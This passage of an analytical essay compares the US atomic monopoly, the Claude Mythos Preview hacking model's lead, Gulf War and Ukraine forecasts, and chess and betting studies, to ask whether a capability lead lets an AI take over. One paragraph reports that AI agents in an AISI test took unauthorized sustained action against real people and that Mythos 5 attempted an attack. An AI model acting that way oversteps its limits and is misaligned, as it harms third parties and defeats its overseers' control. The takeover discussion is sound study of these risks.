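The shortage was partly a choice, though. Scientists left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos after the war, production problems went unsolved, and the government made little effort to build an arsenal until 1947. A leader set on domination would have built more bombs sooner. Politics helps explain why the United States didn't. Voters wanted their soldiers home, and President Harry Truman regarded the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians and kept it under civilian control.

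Moral and political restraint mattered more as the stockpile grew. By 1953 the United States had an estimated 1,170 bombs and the Soviet Union about 120, and few Soviet aircraft could reach American cities. Truman's government had considered preventive war in 1950 and rejected it. One participant in a forum thread, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, thought the United States probably had a decisive advantage but did not use it. Another replied that killing millions outside self-defense would have been politically unacceptable, and that what counts as a decisive advantage therefore depends on the values of whoever holds it.

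This last point matters because an AI might not share those values. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. One of Grace's commenters suggested that the United States would probably have declined a gamble with even odds of world dominance and its own destruction, while an AI that cared only about its expected gains and had no moral objection might accept. American restraint is therefore weak evidence about what such an AI would do. The shortage of bombs is still relevant, because any new power has to produce enough of whatever makes it powerful.

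### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

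Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could fix their software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. It predicted that others would soon have similar capabilities, possibly including people who wouldn't use them safely.

A company gains from impressive claims about its own product, so independent tests matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. The next-best model completed half the steps on average. But the simulated network had no defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected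 one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organizations had also started spending much more on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program whose maintainers had already run other AI tools on the code. Its practical advantage may have come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better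 judging which flaws were serious.

To put seven months into the formula, we need a doubling time for hacking skill. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, seven months corresponds to a factor of about 2.8, and Epoch AI's interval gives a range of 1.6 to 6.8. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI and AISI measure different things.

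### How quickly other models followed

By one measure, Mythos Preview's lead over rivals lasted about three weeks. On 30 April Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. On AISI's hardest individual tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

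But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. A newer version finished the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. In June, Epoch AI still judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. The length of the lead therefore depends on which test is used, as it does for the fusion bomb.

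The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skills increasingly emerge from general improvements in programming and autonomy. OpenAI therefore didn't need to copy Anthropic's work on hacking. Any company that improves its model's programming is likely to improve its hacking too, so a monopoly is very hard to keep.

The spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matters more for safety because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models in mid-2026 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. They were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model from that earlier period and $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model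 AISI tested. AISI warned against using the time gap to predict when open models would match Mythos Preview.

Weeks later, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. The British institute UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model finished the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Anthropic had announced the first model to do so only 100 days before Kimi K3's release.

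Kimi K3 was still well behind the leaders. It completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a test with 41 real flaws in a web browser, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading models did about 20 times.

### What harm followed

By late 2026, the large wave of AI-driven attacks that some had feared had not appeared in the public statistics. Only 8% of the threat reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter mentioned AI as a working part of an attack, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). People still chose the targets, and a Rapid7 executive said that AI had caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation.

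Figures from VulnCheck, another security company, look similar at first. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had used very few of the flaws that AI had found. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that by November organizations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the 2025 total, and that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, a stable share.

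However, if the share really was the same in both years, the number of flaws under attack roughly doubled along with the total. This fits Google's finding that exploitation grew by almost 100%, which Woollacott (2026) reported in October in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Attackers also moved faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

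These figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Publishing more flaws gives attackers more to exploit, even if they don't use AI. We also can't conclude that restricting Mythos Preview prevented a disaster, because GPT-5.5 was publicly available, with its own safeguards, for most of the period.

AISI disclosed that during a routine test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. It later published an investigation into why Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had attempted this attack. Restricting who may use a model doesn't prevent this kind of harm, since no criminals were involved and AISI was an authorized user.

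### The two leads compared

| | Atomic monopoly | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Two bombs against none in 1945, about 170 against one in 1949 | About seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, unclear at finding them |
| Duration | 4 years 1 month | About three weeks on some tests, longer on others |
| Use | Two cities bombed, then deterrence and mostly failed pressure | Partners repaired their own software |
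| Response | Soviet crash program and espionage | Rival models, faster repairs, new limits on access |

The atomic lead was much larger and still didn't bring domination. The Soviet arsenal of 1953 was roughly the size of the American one in 1949, so the Soviets remained about four years behind. But the American advantage in numbers fell from 170:1 to about 10:1, because the American stockpile was taking longer to double. When one side stays a fixed number of years ahead, its lead in capability shrinks if growth slows and widens if growth speeds up, as Kokotajlo expects to happen with AI.

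Faster technological progress would also leave less time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the technology of the past century arriving ten times as fast, while people think and negotiate at their usual pace. The American monopoly would then have lasted about five months, less time than the United Nations spent debating the Baruch Plan in 1946. The leader would also have less time to act, especially if it had to build physical weapons in ordinary factories.

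Anthropic used its lead to help others fix their software, which reduced the value of hacking skill, including its own. This had no real parallel in 1945, because nobody could make a city safe against an atomic bomb. Defense can weaken a lead in hacking even if no one catches up, provided that people install the fixes before attackers use the flaws.

The responses also differed. Stalin tried to match the American bomb as fast as he could, but Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. It removed hacking material from the model's training, which lowered its score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. China also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. In Europe, German banks consulted the authorities about Mythos Preview soon after its announcement, according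 to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

Neither holder tried as hard as it could to turn its lead into control, so we can't learn from these cases how far a ruthless holder would have got. A project with that aim would probably also keep quiet, as the leading companies do in Kokotajlo's scenario. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, so its lead was longer than the release dates suggest. By announcing the model, Anthropic told every competitor that such a system was possible. The United States gave away even more in August 1945, when it published an official technical history of the Manhattan Project within days of bombing Hiroshima. The Soviet government had the history translated and printed tens of thousands of copies.

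## Expert forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

General Groves and the CIA misjudged how long a lead would last. Experts can also misjudge how big a capability gap is and how much it will matter in a fight, and a war tests these estimates quickly. Many specialists published forecasts before the Gulf War of 1991 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most badly underestimated the stronger side in 1991 and badly overestimated it in 2022.

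### Forecasts of American losses in 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition to drive the Iraqi army out. Few American analysts doubted that the coalition would win, so they argued mostly about how many Americans would die. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the best-known estimates. One came from Trevor Dupuy, the retired colonel whose work the institute continues. The institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) gives his figures in detail. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the most pessimistic estimate, from the Center for Defense Information, a private think tank that imagined a six-month war that included capturing Baghdad.

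| Forecaster | Method | US killed and wounded | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, reported September 1990 | computer war games, according to the press | 20,000–30,000 | not given |
| Center for Defense Information, November | judgment of its military specialists | 45,000 | 10,000 |
| Barry Posen, November | casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the milder case |
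| Joshua Epstein, December | mathematical model of combat | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Trevor Dupuy, January 1991 | combat model built on past battles, four plans for a ground attack | 2,422–11,290 | 564–2,068 |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | comparison of the armies' quality | not given | under 1,000 |
| Actual result | | about 615 | 148 |

The ground war lasted four days. Besides those killed in combat, 235 Americans died in accidents and from other causes, according to the institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). The defense analyst Stephen Biddle calculated in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the best published casualty forecast was three times too high and that most were more than ten times too high. Still, Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that nearly all the private analysts correctly expected a short, decisive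 war and generally did better than the Pentagon.

Army planners relied partly on lookup tables to forecast casualties. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) reproduces one that gives daily losses as a percentage of a unit's strength. A division attacking a fortified zone would lose 6.3% of its people in battle on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. A division of 16,000 people would therefore lose about 3,000 in five days, and six or seven divisions would lose roughly 20,000. In mid-February 1991, the Army's personnel command was still forecasting 20,000 casualties for the first five days, though it may not have calculated the number this way. The table's percentages came mainly from the First World War and the Korean War, and they did not account for the enemy's skill.

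Planners also had a good reason to make high estimates. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, told senators after the war that 20,000 had been a worst-case estimate, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The military had prepared 18,000 hospital beds, and too few would have been much worse than too many.

The earliest official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force. Fear of heavy losses was one reason the government sent a second Army corps and approved a flanking attack through the desert. A forecast can be reasonable at the time and look foolish later because people acted on it.

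Dupuy's model tried to measure differences in fighting quality, but it used the wrong troop numbers. He assumed that 480,000 Iraqis faced 435,000 coalition troops. A later Air Force study put the Iraqi force at 336,000 in January, and desertion and bombing left only 200,000–220,000 to face about 540,000 coalition troops on the ground. The coalition, which Dupuy had assumed was slightly outnumbered, therefore had an advantage of about 2.5 to one. Dupuy also admitted to underestimating the bombing, the surprise and the coalition's superior effectiveness. Once he knew the actual outcome, he reran the model with new assumptions and got just under 500 casualties.

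Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, did best without a combat model. In *Liberation in Less Than a Week* (1991), he argued that the Iraqis fought well from fortified positions but were inept in mobile tank battles, which the US Army had spent 40 years training for. He had published much the same forecast in January, before the bombing began.

His picture of the battle was less accurate. He expected the decisive breakthrough on a 20-mile stretch of the Saudi-Kuwaiti border and thought the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, would probably stay out of the fighting. The main attack went around to the west, and several Guard divisions fought against it. His upper estimate of 1,000 deaths was nearly seven times the actual number. He judged the two armies better than anyone else in the table, although one of many forecasters was bound to come closest.

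### How Iraqi mistakes multiplied the effect of new weapons

Most explanations of the coalition's low losses credit either its advanced weapons or the Iraqi army's weakness. Biddle argued that neither was enough by itself. Air attacks destroyed about half of Iraq's tanks in the area, but around 2,000 survived, and at least 600 belonged to units that fought back. By comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. US Marines in tanks from the 1960s suffered no heavier losses than Army units with the newest model.

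Biddle found that Iraqi weakness did not adequately explain the coalition's low loss rate in 1991 either. Israel was much more skilled than its opponents in 1967, yet its loss rate was more than ten times the coalition's.

He proposed that new technology had made mistakes far more damaging. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when an American cavalry regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed the Americans where to aim and couldn't stop a tank shell. Iraqi lookouts gave no warning, and after weeks of bombing, crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles. The Americans had thermal sights, which detect heat and work through blowing sand. In about 40 minutes, one group of nine American tanks and 12 lighter vehicles destroyed 37 tanks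 and 32 other armored vehicles.

Researchers had reconstructed the battle in enough detail to refight it on a computer. Biddle compared runs in which they corrected Iraqi mistakes, removed American technology or made the Americans less skillful. The American force had 68 vehicles:

| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bad positions and no warning (as in the real battle) | full | 2 |
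| No warning only | full | 5 |
| Bad positions only | full | about 2 |
| Neither | full | almost 50 |
| Bad positions and no warning | no thermal sights | 16 |
| Bad positions only | no thermal sights | 39 |
| Bad positions and no warning | no thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Bad positions and no warning, but Americans arrive strung out | full | more than 25 |

If the Iraqis fix their warning system but still have bad positions, Americans with thermal sights lose about two vehicles, the same as without the fix. Americans without thermal sights lose 39 vehicles instead of 16. The value of the fix depends on the enemy's equipment, so a forecaster can't estimate the effects of technology and skill separately and add them up.

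In these results, fixing either Iraqi mistake alone barely helped, while fixing both turned a massacre into a battle the Americans might have lost. If defenses against an AI with much better technology worked the same way, years of improvement could seem useless until the last serious weakness was fixed.

### Objections to Biddle

The political scientist Daryl Press argued that superior technology and superior skill were each sufficient for the coalition's victory, and he used two battles as evidence. Biddle (1997) responded to both examples in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. In one of them, Burqan, poorly equipped Marines beat an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle answered that defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses, whereas in most of the war's ground combat Americans were attacking prepared positions.

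The battle of Wadi al-Batin provides little evidence of how the American tanks' armor would have fared against good crews. The tanks won at very short range, which Press took to show that their armor would have beaten even a skilled defense. But at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only four to 11 hits in total, which is terrible shooting at that distance, and they still destroyed four American tanks.

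Biddle and Press were also answering different questions. Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's losses were the lowest in history for such an attack, while Press wanted to explain why the war was so one-sided. The coalition could have lost ten times as many people and still won easily. Press's question is more relevant to the argument about AI, which concerns who ends up in control.

Other critics preferred a single main cause. Thomas Keaney stressed air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts stressed how much better the coalition understood what was happening on the battlefield. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, concluded that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary". John Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, argued that the Iraqis mostly didn't fight. Biddle agreed about the conscripts on the border but pointed out that the Republican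 Guard did fight and even counterattacked.

The simulations are good evidence that skill and technology can interact strongly, but weaker evidence of how strongly they did in the actual war. They cover one small battle, and the computer model may exaggerate some effects. In the run where the Iraqis make neither mistake, the model also gives them American-level skill in everything else, so it describes a different army with Iraqi equipment rather than the real Iraqi army with two problems fixed.

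### Forecasts of a quick Russian victory

In January 2022, Samuel Charap and Scott Boston of the RAND Corporation argued in *Foreign Policy* that Western weapons wouldn't make a difference to Ukraine. In early February, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a Russian invasion. Russia attacked from several directions on 24 February. Its troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv but never took the city, and by early April they had withdrawn from northern Ukraine. The war went on for years, and Ukrainian drones and missiles eventually reached Moscow and St. Petersburg, according to CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*.

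*The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), by the strategy scholars Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, investigates why the forecasts failed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the report. Their *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (2024) describes the forecasters as prominent analysts at the most influential Western research organizations, many of them political scientists who follow the Russian military. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion and What They're Still Missing* lists RAND, The Economist, Foreign Affairs and The New York Times among the publishers of such analysis. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* describes unwarranted pessimism about Ukraine as long entrenched among analysts.

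The historian Hew Strachan, who wrote the report's foreword, traces part of the failure to *The Military Balance*, a respected yearbook that counts each country's troops and equipment. In late 2020 Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and a similar advantage in tanks and guns. But the invasion force on the border in December 2021 numbered about 175,000, fewer than Ukraine's whole active force. It had to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometers that included marshes and wet forest north of Kyiv.

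Strachan says that analysts praised Russia's soldiers as professionals with combat experience in Syria and paid almost no attention to Ukraine's. Ukrainian units had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014, and Western officers had helped train them. Britain filed its trainers' reports separately, and they never reached the people making strategic assessments. The yearbook's tables also left out how determined people are when defending their own country.

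Many analysts expected Russia to win a short conventional war and then face fierce resistance in a long guerrilla war, much as the United States had in Afghanistan and Iraq. Ukraine instead combined conventional and guerrilla warfare from the first day, using its regular army alongside local defense units and small teams that attacked Russian supply lines.

Analysts of the Russian military have a partial defense for overestimating it. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) accepts that Russia did much worse than most of them expected but warns against sweeping conclusions about its military power. CNAS (2022), summarizing a discussion among specialists, adds that Russian units had falsified reports about their condition, and that the invasion plan ignored Russian doctrine and lacked a single commander. It was therefore fairly reasonable, though wrong, for outsiders to expect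 Russia to fight as it trained.

The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) argues that wars are inherently hard to predict. That is a better excuse for missing the scale of Russia's failure than for being so sure of the outcome, since unpredictability is a reason to give modest odds. An analyst who gave Russia a 70% chance of taking Kyiv quickly might have been right about the odds, but a 98% forecast is much harder to defend. Cohen and O'Brien found the experts' certainty as remarkable as their error.

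They start from a known failure and look for its causes, which weakens their report. To learn whether counting tanks usually misleads people, we would also need to study wars in which the side with more tanks won quickly.

### How often the stronger side wins

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft provides a broader set of wars in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He compared armed forces and populations in conflicts since 1800. For each side he multiplied the two numbers together, then halved the stronger side's product because a powerful state usually has commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as unequal if

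(stronger side's forces × population) / 2 ≥ 5 × (weaker side's forces × population)

A war counts as unequal if one side's troops multiplied by its population come to at least ten times the other side's, which is why people often describe these as wars between sides ten times apart in power. But a country with 3.2 times the troops and 3.2 times the population qualifies, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about ten. In 2022 Russia had about 4.3 times Ukraine's active troops and 3.4 times its population. The product is about 15, so the war counts as unequal. The 1991 war between the United States and Iraq easily meets the same threshold.

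The stronger side won about 71% of the 197 wars on the list, but its success fell over time:

| Period | Wars won by the stronger side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% |
| 1950–1998 | 45% |

Arreguín-Toft explains much of this by strategy. The stronger side won 76% of wars in which both sides fought in the same general way, either conventionally or by guerrilla war and attacks on civilians. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won 63% of the wars. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found a similar decline in states' success against rebels across 286 insurgencies, so the trend probably isn't just a product of one researcher's choices.

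The exact percentages are less certain. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates as defeats for the stronger side. Each period averages about 50 wars, so reclassifying a few stalemates could push the last figure above half. His measure also leaves out wealth, technology and foreign aid, although Soviet and Chinese support mattered a great deal to North Vietnam. In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), Patricia Sullivan argues that a strong state's chances of winning depend heavily on its aims, because destroying an army takes less cooperation from the enemy than changing a population's behavior.

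It is also hard to assign each side one strategy for a whole war. Ukraine's defense in 2022 combined conventional and guerrilla warfare. Arreguín-Toft's theory favors Russia if that defense is classed as conventional, and Ukraine if it is classed as guerrilla war.

The list also leaves out disputes in which the weaker side gave in without a war, so it probably understates the advantage of being stronger. And it includes many colonial wars and rebellions, which are poor guides to an invasion by tanks. Even so, anyone who thought a Russian victory was nearly certain needed strong evidence that this war was unlike those on the list.

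These figures show that a side with far more resources often fails to win, so skill, will or strategy may decide a war. They don't measure how much a capability gap matters, because troops and population are resources. Supporters of the takeover argument can cite these failures, since the AI they describe would start with few resources. But in many of these wars the weaker side won by outlasting a foreign army that could go home, which is much easier than taking over the world.

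### What equipment counts leave out

In both wars, forecasters began with what they could count, such as tanks, which are easy to find and compare. How well crews shoot and whether soldiers will stay and fight are hard to observe before the fighting starts. Relying on equipment counts made Iraq in 1991 and Russia in 2022 look much more dangerous than they were. Biddle's work implies that even accurate measures of equipment and skill aren't enough without knowing how the two combine.

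It is hard to estimate how much power an AI's capabilities would give it for the same reason. Test scores and chip counts are like tank counts. The outcome would also depend on how well people used their own tools, whether they kept resisting, and whether their mistakes were ones the AI could exploit.

When forecasters correct for one surprise, they can also contribute to the next. After 1991, many military planners came to believe that precise weapons and superior information would win wars quickly, and some analysts in 2022 expected Russia to win in a similar way. The Afghan army had collapsed in August 2021, much faster than American officials had predicted, and this may have made a Ukrainian collapse seem more likely too.

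### Why two wars cannot show a bias

The forecasts before these two wars are famous because they failed, and forecasts that came true attract few studies. We therefore can't use these two cases to estimate experts' average error, or to conclude that experts underrate the stronger side about as often as they overrate it.

Whether the forecasting errors in 1991 and 2022 ran in the same direction depends on how we describe the two sides. Forecasters underrated the stronger side in 1991 and overrated it in 2022. But both times they overrated a large army with mostly Soviet-designed equipment, under a ruler whose officers had reason to hide bad news.

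The forecasts also had different effects. Fear of losses in 1991 encouraged a safer plan, which helped make the casualty forecasts too high. In 2022, according to CSIS's summary of *The Russia-Ukraine War*, pessimism about Ukraine limited the weapons it received before the invasion and delayed some deliveries afterward. The pessimists were wrong even though their advice had made a Ukrainian defeat more likely.

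To find a general bias, researchers would have to choose wars without considering whether the forecasts were right, then compare expert predictions made beforehand with the results. Suppose experts overrate the stronger side in 60% of wars and underrate it in the rest. Researchers would need about 190 independent wars to detect that bias reliably. That is roughly as many as Arreguín-Toft found in two centuries, and for most of those nobody recorded what the experts expected.

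## Experiments on judging skill differences

People's judgments of capability gaps are much easier to test in chess than in war. Tournament chess players have official ratings and can predict their results, so researchers can test thousands of them at once. Psychologists distinguish two errors in self-assessment. Overestimation means rating one's own performance too high, such as expecting 80% on an exam and getting 60%. Overplacement means rating oneself too high relative to others. A person can make either error without the other, and only overplacement is a mistake about a gap between people.

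### Chess players who think they are underrated

Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The players gave their current official rating and the rating they thought would reflect their real ability. They also predicted the results of ten-game matches against imaginary opponents with various ratings. According to *Why losers have delusions of grandeur*, the question about real ability in an earlier pilot was "What do you think your rating should be to reflect your true current strength?"

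Most chess players knew their ratings, but on average they claimed to be 89 Elo points stronger than those ratings indicated. Young (2025) reports that about 29% thought their rating was accurate and 14% thought it was too high, so about 57% felt underrated. Because a chess rating only measures strength relative to other players, this overestimate is a case of overplacement. The lowest-rated players overestimated their strength the most, while top-rated players were accurate on average.

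Some of the players who felt underrated could have been right, because ratings lag behind improvement. So Heck and colleagues checked the ratings again a year later. Only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed.

That figure sounds damning, but even a truly underrated player climbs slowly. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) gives the expected change per game as

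K × (true expected score − score predicted by the ratings)

where K is a constant that limits how far one game can move a rating. With K at 20, a common value, a player who is 89 points better than their rating gains about 2.5 points per game against equally rated opponents, and less as the gap closes. They would need about 25 games to get halfway. A player who enters two tournaments a year could be right about their strength and still miss the target. But if the claims had been right on average, ratings should at least have moved towards them, and Young reports that the team found no evidence that these players had been better than their ratings.

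Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to eliminate the error, although few studies have offered much money. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked entrants at a 2005 tournament in Sintra, Portugal, what share of the field they would beat. The organizers had posted everyone's rating at the door. Players overestimated their finishing position by 6 to 7 percentiles, and their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had used what they knew about the other entrants. An exact forecast earned €10, but a forecast that missed by four percentiles or more earned nothing, so players who couldn't be that precise had little reason to try.

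Poker players in the same study did worse. They overestimated their position by 7 to 10 percentiles, and their forecasts were no better than random guesses. Luck matters more in poker, and the players knew much less about their opponents. Good public ratings evidently help people judge where they stand, though some optimism remains.

### Misjudging oneself and misjudging the gap

A player who expects too much against a stronger opponent may have an inflated view of their own strength, or may think that rating gaps matter less than they do. These mistakes have different effects. The table shows how many points a player should expect from 100 games according to the Elo formula, and how many they would expect if they made one of the two mistakes:

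| Opponent's lead | Elo formula | Player who adds 89 points to their own rating | Player who shrinks every gap by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 | 50 |
| 200 | 24 | 35 | 32 |
| 400 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 800 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Asking people to predict a match against an equal shows whether they overrate themselves, because there is no skill gap to misjudge. Heck and colleagues' players expected to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. This fits their claims about their ratings, since an 89-point rating advantage gives an expected score of 63 to 37, or 1.7 to one. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that average players expected to win six games out of ten against an equal, and weaker players expected to win even more.

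The players also expected to do better across the whole set of matches than their ratings predicted. Overrating their own skill or underestimating the skill gap would make them expect too much against stronger opponents, so this result doesn't show whether they misjudged the gaps as well. It would even be accurate to treat the gaps as slightly smaller than the ratings imply. Jeff Sonas, who analyzes chess statistics, found in large sets of tournament games that favorites score somewhat less than the Elo formula predicts.

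### Expecting to do better next time

Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, followed members of a local bridge club for two months. The players predicted their results before each session and learned afterward how they had done. They knew how they compared with the other members and remembered their past results without bias, but they kept predicting better results than they got. Weaker players overestimated their results the most.

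When people predict their own results, they may be stating a goal because they think aiming high will help them play better. Simmons and Massey (2012) raise this objection to many studies of optimism. They avoided the problem by asking American football fans to predict the winner of a single game, which no fan could affect. Fans were much more likely than neutral observers to pick the fans' favorite team, even when a correct answer paid $50. Some optimism is therefore sincere, though sincere optimism may not explain all of the bridge players' errors.

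### Bets on outsiders

Gamblers usually have no personal stake in a horse's reputation, so their bets are a better test of whether people misjudge gaps between others. At most racetracks, bets on longshots lose much more money than bets on favorites. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias.

Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers studied it in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (2010), using millions of starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. The track keeps part of every pool, so most gamblers lose:

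| Bet | Average return |
|---|---|
| The favorite in every race | −5.5% |
| Horses at random | −23% |
| Horses at 100 to 1 or longer | −61% |

At 100 to 1, a winning $1 bet pays back $101. If gamblers lose 61 cents of each dollar, such horses win about once in 260 races. For these bets to lose only the average 23%, the horses would have to win about once in 130 races. Gamblers therefore bet as if these horses had about twice their real chance of winning. Doubling someone's odds is the same as adding 120 Elo points, so the error is about as large as the chess players' error about themselves.

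Gamblers may misperceive small chances, or they may know the chances and enjoy the possibility of a huge win. Either explanation can fit the prices of simple bets, but the two predict different prices for bets on which horses will finish first and second, in order. Snowberg and Wolfers compared these predictions with real prices and found that misperception fitted better.

Bookmakers can also cause the bias by offering poor odds on outsiders, to protect themselves from gamblers with inside information. That can't explain the American results, because at those tracks the gamblers' own bets set the odds. But researchers have found little sign of the bias at Hong Kong's racetracks.

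The bias leads people to overrate whichever side they consider unlikely to win. They might overrate humanity's small chance if they think a superintelligence would almost certainly win, or an escaped AI's chance if they think it would almost certainly fail.

### A point against Serena Williams

In July 2019 the polling company YouGov asked 1,732 British adults whether they thought they could win a point off Serena Williams if they were playing their very best tennis. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Point to prove* (2019), 12% of men and 3% of women said yes, and 74% of men said no. SBS's *One in eight men think they could win a point* reports that 14% of men and 10% of women didn't know.

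The poll question doesn't specify how many points the men would play against Williams. The shortest possible match, two sets of 6–0, includes at least 24 points on her serve. If she double-faulted on 4% of them, her opponent would have a 62% chance of winning at least one point without hitting a good shot. She could also serve gently and still win the match. The men's answers depend on which contest they imagined, so the poll is poor evidence that they misjudged her ability.

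### Weak performers who see better answers

People who aren't told how large a skill gap is have to judge it from what the other side does. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that this is hardest for the least skilled people, because recognizing a good answer takes the same skills as giving one.

"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) describes an experiment on whether students judge their own grammar skill more accurately after seeing other students' work. Several weeks after a grammar test, the students with the lowest and highest scores graded five other students' tests, which covered a wide range of scores, and then rated themselves again. The weakest students, who were really at about the 10th percentile, had placed their scores at about the 60th, and they didn't lower this estimate after seeing the better tests. The strongest students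 raised theirs from about the 70th percentile to about the 80th, closer to their true position near the 90th.

The strong students had apparently assumed that others did nearly as well. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* describes this as the false-consensus effect. Stronger performers can therefore underestimate a gap too, though they correct the mistake more easily when they see weaker performers' work. Fewer than 40 students took part in this stage, so the result needs support from larger studies.

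### Whether statistics explain the Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the pattern in which weak performers overrate themselves most. Critics argue that regression to the mean can produce much of it. If people know only roughly where they rank, those at the bottom will tend to guess too high and those at the top too low.

Kruger and Dunning's study of 65 students' sense of humor shows how far this can go. On average, the students placed themselves at the 66th percentile, 16 points too high. The correlation between their guesses and their real ranks was 0.39. These figures, together with the spread of the guesses, imply roughly this straight line:

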